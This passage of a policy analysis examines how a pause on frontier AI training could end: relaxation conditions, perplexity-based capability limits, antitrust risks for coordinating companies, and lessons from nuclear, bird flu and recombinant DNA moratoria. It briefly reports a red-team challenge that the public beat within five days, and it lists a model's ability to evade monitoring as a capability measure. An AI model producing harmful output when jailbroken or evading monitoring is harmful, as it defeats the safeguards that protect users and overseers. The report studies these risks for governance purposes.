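Negotiators would find little to copy in existing treaties. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and none sets criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly cover what happens when one state wants to leave. If a pause agreement had no exit terms, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would generally require every party's consent to end it, so any one state could keep all the others paused.

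Finke grades possible relaxation conditions on four criteria, which Finke ranks from most to least important: whether the conditions track the real danger (accuracy), how much freedom they leave to states (sovereignty), whether everyone can tell that the parties have met them (verifiability), and whether they have worked before (precedent).

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent | Main weakness |
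|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High | The date arrives whether or not AI is safer |
| Expert judgment that preparations are adequate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Experts and governments may weigh the risks differently |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Anyone who wants the pause to continue can cause an incident |
| Withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances | Low | Low | High | Medium | Members may dispute whether the circumstances qualify |

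Governments could ask an expert council to estimate the overall risk or to judge whether researchers have solved particular problems. A specific test is easier to check but may miss the danger. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

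A lack of incidents during a pause is weak evidence that training can safely resume, because the safety of existing models is a poor guide to the safety of the stronger ones that would follow. A condition requiring no incidents would also be hard to meet. One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors, so the condition would have to count only the most serious incidents.

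Finke recommends combining several of these. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would work out conditions for relaxing it, subject to the parties' approval. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is shorter than the notice period in about 70 percent of a sample of 86 international agreements. If no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

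Putting off writing the conditions makes sense, since nobody can yet define adequate safety. But an extension also requires agreement, so a state that wants to race could reject both the conditions and the extension and wait for the pause to lapse. Finke suggests letting a subset of the signatories approve the conditions. Scher and colleagues would put a US–China council in charge of their agreement, partly because fewer parties can change the terms faster. Either country could presumably still block a change.

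Because giving notice warns a state's rivals, states will use the withdrawal clause only if they expect inspectors to catch a secret restart.

### Why a known end date invites preparation

Finke's main worry about a fixed date is that developers who are confident the pause won't be renewed can spend its last months preparing for larger training runs. They might order chips, collect data and plan experiments, much of which a ban on training would allow. All of them would then be ready to use their overhang on the same day. The parties could restrict preparation as well, but inspectors would find that harder to enforce than a ban on training. The date would also give lobbyists a deadline to organize around.

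If the restart depends on a safety condition instead of a fixed date, companies can't be sure when to have their chips ready. But the parties then lose the protection of a shared restart date. A compromise would fix the date but keep a compute limit that rises in steps, since stockpiling chips is less worthwhile if nobody is allowed to use most of them for another year.

### Perplexity as a common limit

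Instead of setting a date, the parties could agree on how capable a model may become before everyone stops to check its safety. They would then need a measure of capability that works for every developer. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and OpenAI followed a week later with its broader proposal for limits on superintelligence.

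A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Over *N* tokens,

*log-perplexity* = −(1/*N*) × (the sum of ln *p* over all tokens)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions. This is also the pretraining loss, the quantity that pretraining tries to reduce.

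GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.7.

Pachocki wants developers to commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until researchers reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Everyone waiting at the limit could then resume together, with no date set in advance.

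A limit on perplexity would account for better algorithms and data, which a limit on compute does not. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, finds three drawbacks to using perplexity this way. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), describes them.

The first is that perplexity misses whatever a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares the loss of several OpenAI models with a general index of their capabilities:

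| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being nearly three years apart. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity may now be a better guide than it was.

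Kaplan's other two objections are that developers under a limit could change their scores by adjusting how they train a model or format the test, and that they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover and which could be more dangerous. Both responses seem likely with so much money at stake.

Comparing developers is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.2, but one treats the word as a single token and the other as two. Their average losses per token are then 1.2 and 0.6, so Anthropic would appear much closer to a fixed limit than it was. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but OpenAI and Anthropic also test their models on different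 text, each using its own code. An auditor would have to run every developer's model on the same hidden text.

Developers may not want to reveal that much. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the scores helps competitors see where OpenAI stands. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Evaluators might be able to check a limit privately, but rivals would have to trust their findings.

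Kaplan would use several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its compute. The last measure would be especially useful during a pause, because it could show whether chips meant to serve customers had been used for training. But the more measures an agreement uses, the more its parties can argue about whether someone has crossed the limit.

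### Whether competitors may agree on a date

Companies also face a legal obstacle that governments don't. US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreed restart date would commit them to hold back better products until then. A company can legally delay its own training, as Anthropic did, but it risks breaking that law if it does so on the understanding that its rivals will delay too.

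Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe construction, but the court did not accept this as a reason to suppress competition.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar public statements don't by themselves prove an agreement, so the subscribers will need other evidence. A signed agreement on a restart date would give future plaintiffs much better evidence.

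Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Altman may be right about sharing test methods or warning rivals of a dangerous flaw, but a joint decision on when to resume training is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). With guidance, companies would know what regulators are likely to challenge. But guidance would not bind the courts or stop private lawsuits such as the one in September, so cautious lawyers might still advise against agreeing on a date.

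The safest solution is for a government to set the date or the conditions by law, since companies would then be obeying the law rather than making a deal with one another. They may lobby for such a law together. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones that companies could adopt individually. Individual limits would probably be easier to defend than a joint promise, but a company could drop its own limit, and its rivals would have no agreement to enforce.

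## What happened when earlier moratoria ended

In 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons at about the same time without signing a treaty. Nearly three years later, the Soviet Union was the first to resume. AI companies would be doing roughly the same thing if each adopted its own limit and promised the others nothing. Biologists have also suspended risky experiments, on recombinant DNA in the 1970s and on bird flu in 2012, and did not all resume on the same date.

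### Nuclear powers stop without a treaty

On August 22, 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a permanent ban would begin. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the date for the talks but not the suspension, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985). William Ogle helped run the American tests and wrote this history for the US government.

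All three countries hurried to finish tests before the deadline, and the Soviet Union kept testing until November 3. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 116 tests in 1958, more than twice as many as in 1957. AI developers facing an agreed pause would have the same reason to start large training runs just before it.

The moratorium then held for 34 months, although it had no inspections and no firm end date. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and had tested four by April 1961. The Soviet negotiator said that more French tests might compel the Soviet Union to resume testing. This may have been only an excuse, but the Soviet Union could use it because a country outside the moratorium was testing.

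By 1961 American and Soviet weapons scientists were pressing for tests, and neither government wanted the blame for resuming first. In late July Khrushchev told John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that he had so far put off a decision on testing. He said he cheered up his scientists by telling them that the Americans would resume and free them to do the same. In early August Kennedy asked a panel of scientists whether they would resume testing first if the Soviets were not cheating and would respond with atmospheric tests. Wolfgang Panofsky and Norris Bradbury said no, and John Foster of the Livermore weapons laboratory said yes.

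Khrushchev had misled McCloy. On July 10 he had told his weapons scientists that testing would resume that fall (Wellerstein, 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that more tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev angrily told him to stay out of politics.

The Soviet government announced on August 30, 1961, that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first bomb of the new series on September 1. *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), a secret U.S. State Department intelligence estimate written a week later, gives two main motives. The Soviet military wanted data, especially for missile defense, and Khrushchev wanted to look tough in the crisis over West Berlin. So a dispute unrelated to testing helped determine when testing resumed. A dispute over Taiwan, for example, could likewise help end an AI pause between the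 United States and China.

### What the Soviets had prepared

The Soviet Union carried out 45 tests in 65 days, 14 of them larger than a megaton. No country could have improvised a series like that. According to the intelligence estimate, work on the test sites had been going on for many months. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that the Soviets began digging test tunnels on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya in 1960, in the middle of the moratorium.

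American officials had worried more about secret tests than about secret preparation. Kennedy's panel told him in August that the Soviets could have tested secretly, but it had no evidence that they had. But the Soviets could gain a large head start without cheating, because the moratorium did not forbid preparing to test.

The preparations don't prove that the Soviet government always meant to restart. The estimate calls them "contingent", and the United States was preparing too. By August 1961 it had about 20,000 feet of tunnel in Nevada and four drilled holes. But U.S. officials put off drilling more holes and buying cable because they feared that news of the work would make the United States look insincere at the talks. Reporters toured the site in July and wrote about the tunnels anyway. The Soviet government did not have to worry about its press, so a moratorium that left preparation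 unmonitored favored the more secretive side. An AI pause that let parties stockpile chips, data and untested designs without inspection would probably also favor the more secretive parties.

The Soviets also showed how quickly a party can use stockpiled work. Wellerstein describes how a team under Sakharov designed and built the largest bomb in history in about four months, using a casing left over from an abandoned 1956 project and a design principle tested in 1958. A colleague's calculations suggested that the bomb would fail. Sakharov disagreed but could not prove it, and he changed the design only days before the test. The bomb exploded on October 30 with a force of 50 megatons. AI developers with an overhang might be just as tempted to combine earlier work with new ideas to meet a political deadline.

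### How fast the United States followed

Kennedy ordered underground tests on September 5, 1961. His *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (Kennedy, 1961) left open for four more days an offer to end all tests that produced fallout. The Soviets kept testing, and the United States resumed testing two weeks after they had.

That test was meant more to show resolve than to gather data. On August 31 the Atomic Energy Commission had told its laboratories to test something by mid-September and said that meeting the date mattered more than the data. The senior staff at Los Alamos, the other main weapons laboratory, unanimously thought this "insane", because they feared the United States might test before the Soviets did. A paused AI company might also start a training run before it was ready, just to show investors that it was back.

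Atmospheric tests took almost eight months to resume. Part of the delay was political, since Kennedy made the final decision only in March 1962. But the United States had also disbanded the organization that ran its Pacific tests and dismantled most of the site. Underground testing restarted faster because the laboratories had kept their people on related work, such as nuclear rockets and methods of detecting other countries' tests. Ogle's colleagues, who finished the book after his death, call this a lucky side effect of programs with other purposes. An AI developer whose training staff spent a pause on inference and safety research would probably also restart faster than one that had let them go.

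Some of the Pacific tests went badly. In June 1962 a missile exploded 59 seconds after launch and scattered debris over Johnston Island. In July another burned on its launch pad and contaminated it with plutonium. Kennedy was pressing for speed, but engineers blamed the June accident on equipment attached to the missile, so haste may not have been the cause.

The Arms Control Association figures show how much testing followed:

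| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

More tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. From 1959 to 1962 the world averaged 63 tests a year, slightly more than in 1957, so the moratorium seems to have postponed tests without preventing many.

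### What each side lost

The Soviet head start weakened the United States' competitive position but did not end its lead. Kennedy said in *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), the White House address announcing the Pacific tests, that the Soviets had made major gains in warheads of one to five megatons but had not achieved superiority. He had good reason to stress the Soviet gains, so his admission that they fell short is believable. The United States also had many times more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. This fits Gan's model, in which a distant follower that restarts first narrows the gap without closing it.

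People everywhere bore some of the harm, whether or not their countries tested weapons. In 1958 Sakharov calculated that every megaton exploded, even in a "clean" bomb, would cause about 6,600 premature deaths over 8,000 years. At that rate, the 50-megaton test alone would cause about 330,000. Scientists still dispute how harmful the small doses of radiation involved are.

The restart also damaged trust. Kennedy said the United States would never again offer an uninspected moratorium. He rejected keeping laboratories on standby too, arguing that top scientists would not concentrate on preparing an experiment that might never take place.

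Both sides then argued over inspections. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that Kennedy was willing to accept as few as five or six a year, while Khrushchev offered two or three. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Tests continued underground, where they were harder to detect. The treaty prevented most of the fallout but did not stop the arms race, and Burr and Montford think it even contributed to it by making underground tests routine.

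The American military supported the treaty on condition that the country stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly. The Air Force kept special aircraft and held exercises for this purpose, but money and interest ran out, and the program had effectively ended by 1975. AI developers' ability to restart quickly might also fade during a ten-year pause, although their chips would still be running.

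Some of the moratorium's damage became clear only in later tests. American designers had approved some weapons without testing them because they trusted their theories and computer models. Robert Thorn, deputy director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1985 that those tests had uncovered problems in several weapon systems. Thorn was arguing against a test ban, but his warning also applies to safety research during an AI pause. Researchers who can study only old models could become too confident that their methods will work on new ones.

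### Bird flu researchers restart country by country

Virologists managed a much more orderly restart. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. Critics feared an accident or misuse. On January 20, 2012, researchers said they would suspend such work for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted just over a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*.

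Flu researchers ended their moratorium on work with modified H5N1 viruses in a joint letter on January 23, 2013. MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium* reports that all 40 scientists who had signed the original moratorium also signed the letter. The letter said that the moratorium had achieved its aims in some countries and nearly done so in others, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*. Scientists could resume where the authorities had settled the conditions for the research, and those elsewhere should wait, so the joint decision allowed for a staggered restart.

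The European Union's members, Canada and China had rules in place, and Japan was about to, but the United States did not. Fouchier was therefore the only scientist studying airborne spread in mammals who could announce that he would restart soon, MDedge reports. Kawaoka had to wait because the US government, which funded the work, was still finishing its guidelines, according to WGBH's *Scientists Put an End to Moratorium on Bird Flu Research* (2013). Fouchier also received US funding, which may have limited what his Dutch laboratory could do at first.

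There is no good evidence that Kawaoka's laboratory lost ground by waiting. Kawaoka signed the letter that let Fouchier go first, which suggests he didn't expect to lose much by it. The clearer loss was a year of research. Kawaoka argued that the delay was dangerous because a similar virus could evolve in nature and the experiments might help people prepare for it.

Many of the 40 signatories were judging work they wanted to do themselves, much like an AI company judging its own readiness. Collins and Fauci (2013), in *Statement of Drs. Collins and Fauci concerning intention to lift moratorium*, called the year's discussions highly productive, but they represented an agency that funded the research. Unlike in OpenAI's restart, a scientist who felt ready still needed permission from a government or a funder.

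### One city stops while the others work

In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Berg organized a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The conference recommended that most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

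Scientists had at least provisional common rules before most of them resumed. There is little evidence that any laboratory gained by resuming early. Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers better evidence of the disadvantages of waiting, because the city stopped some of the work again after the rest of the country had resumed.

In July 1976, after two packed hearings on Harvard's plans for a new laboratory, the Cambridge city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments (Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976)). Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had no legal duty to comply, Time noted, but the council's action still delayed their research. The council later extended the moratorium, and a board of citizens studied the risks. In February 1977, after seven months, the council let the work go ahead. Its *Ordinance for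 the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city and added some local rules.

Many Harvard professors thought the delay had let others get ahead. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* gives the example of a discovery that University of California researchers made in the spring of 1977, soon after the moratorium ended. The California researchers might have made it first anyway, and the complaint comes from their competitors.

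Harvard also lost Tom Maniatis, a young assistant professor. According to Gizmodo, he moved a laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York because of the controversy and later developed important techniques for isolating genes. This is only one case, but it suggests that some researchers will leave a paused institution within months. Maniatis could not have known that the moratorium would last only seven months, and the uncertainty may have mattered as much as the delay. A paused AI developer might keep more of its staff if it could tell them what had to happen before training resumed.

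The damage to Cambridge did not last. Cambridge Day credits the debate with leading to the biotechnology boom in the city's Kendall Square. Companies may have liked the settled rules, though they surely also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT.

### How much these cases can tell us about AI

| | Nuclear tests | Bird flu | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Cambridge, 1976–77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals competed for | Military power | Mainly scientific credit | Mainly scientific credit | Scientific credit and staff |
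| Could others see a restart? | Yes, except for small underground tests | Not easily before publication | Not easily before publication | Not easily before publication |
| Were there common rules before anyone resumed? | No | A shared condition, with separate national rules | Yes, provisional ones | Yes, the rest of the country had them |
| Main losses | Fallout, trust and some competitive position | A year of research | Months of research | Months of research and at least one laboratory |

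All the orderly restarts had common rules, unlike the disorderly one. Those rules may have prevented a race, but the type of rivalry may explain both whether the parties agreed on rules and whether they raced. Scientists who compete for credit also review one another's papers and depend on the same funders, so they can agree on rules fairly easily. The United States and the Soviet Union could not even agree on how many inspections to allow each year.

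Competition between American and Chinese AI developers looks more like the nuclear case. Competition among American companies falls between the nuclear and bird flu cases. They have much more money at stake than virologists did, but the US government could withhold permission, as it did with Kawaoka. A staggered restart on the bird flu model therefore seems achievable within one country, if the government is willing to enforce it.

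The nuclear case is too encouraging a guide to AI because the restart of testing was visible. The Soviet Union announced its restart, partly to frighten people, so the United States could respond within two weeks. An AI developer that wanted to overtake a rival would keep its restart quiet, and the rival might lose months before it began to respond.

The effects of a delay may also be larger for AI. Testing one bomb doesn't speed up the design of the next the way a strong AI model can speed up AI research. The United States could safely wait almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests because it already had a large arsenal, which did not become useless when the Soviets tested new weapons. An eight-month delay in training would be longer than the average American lead over China in AI.
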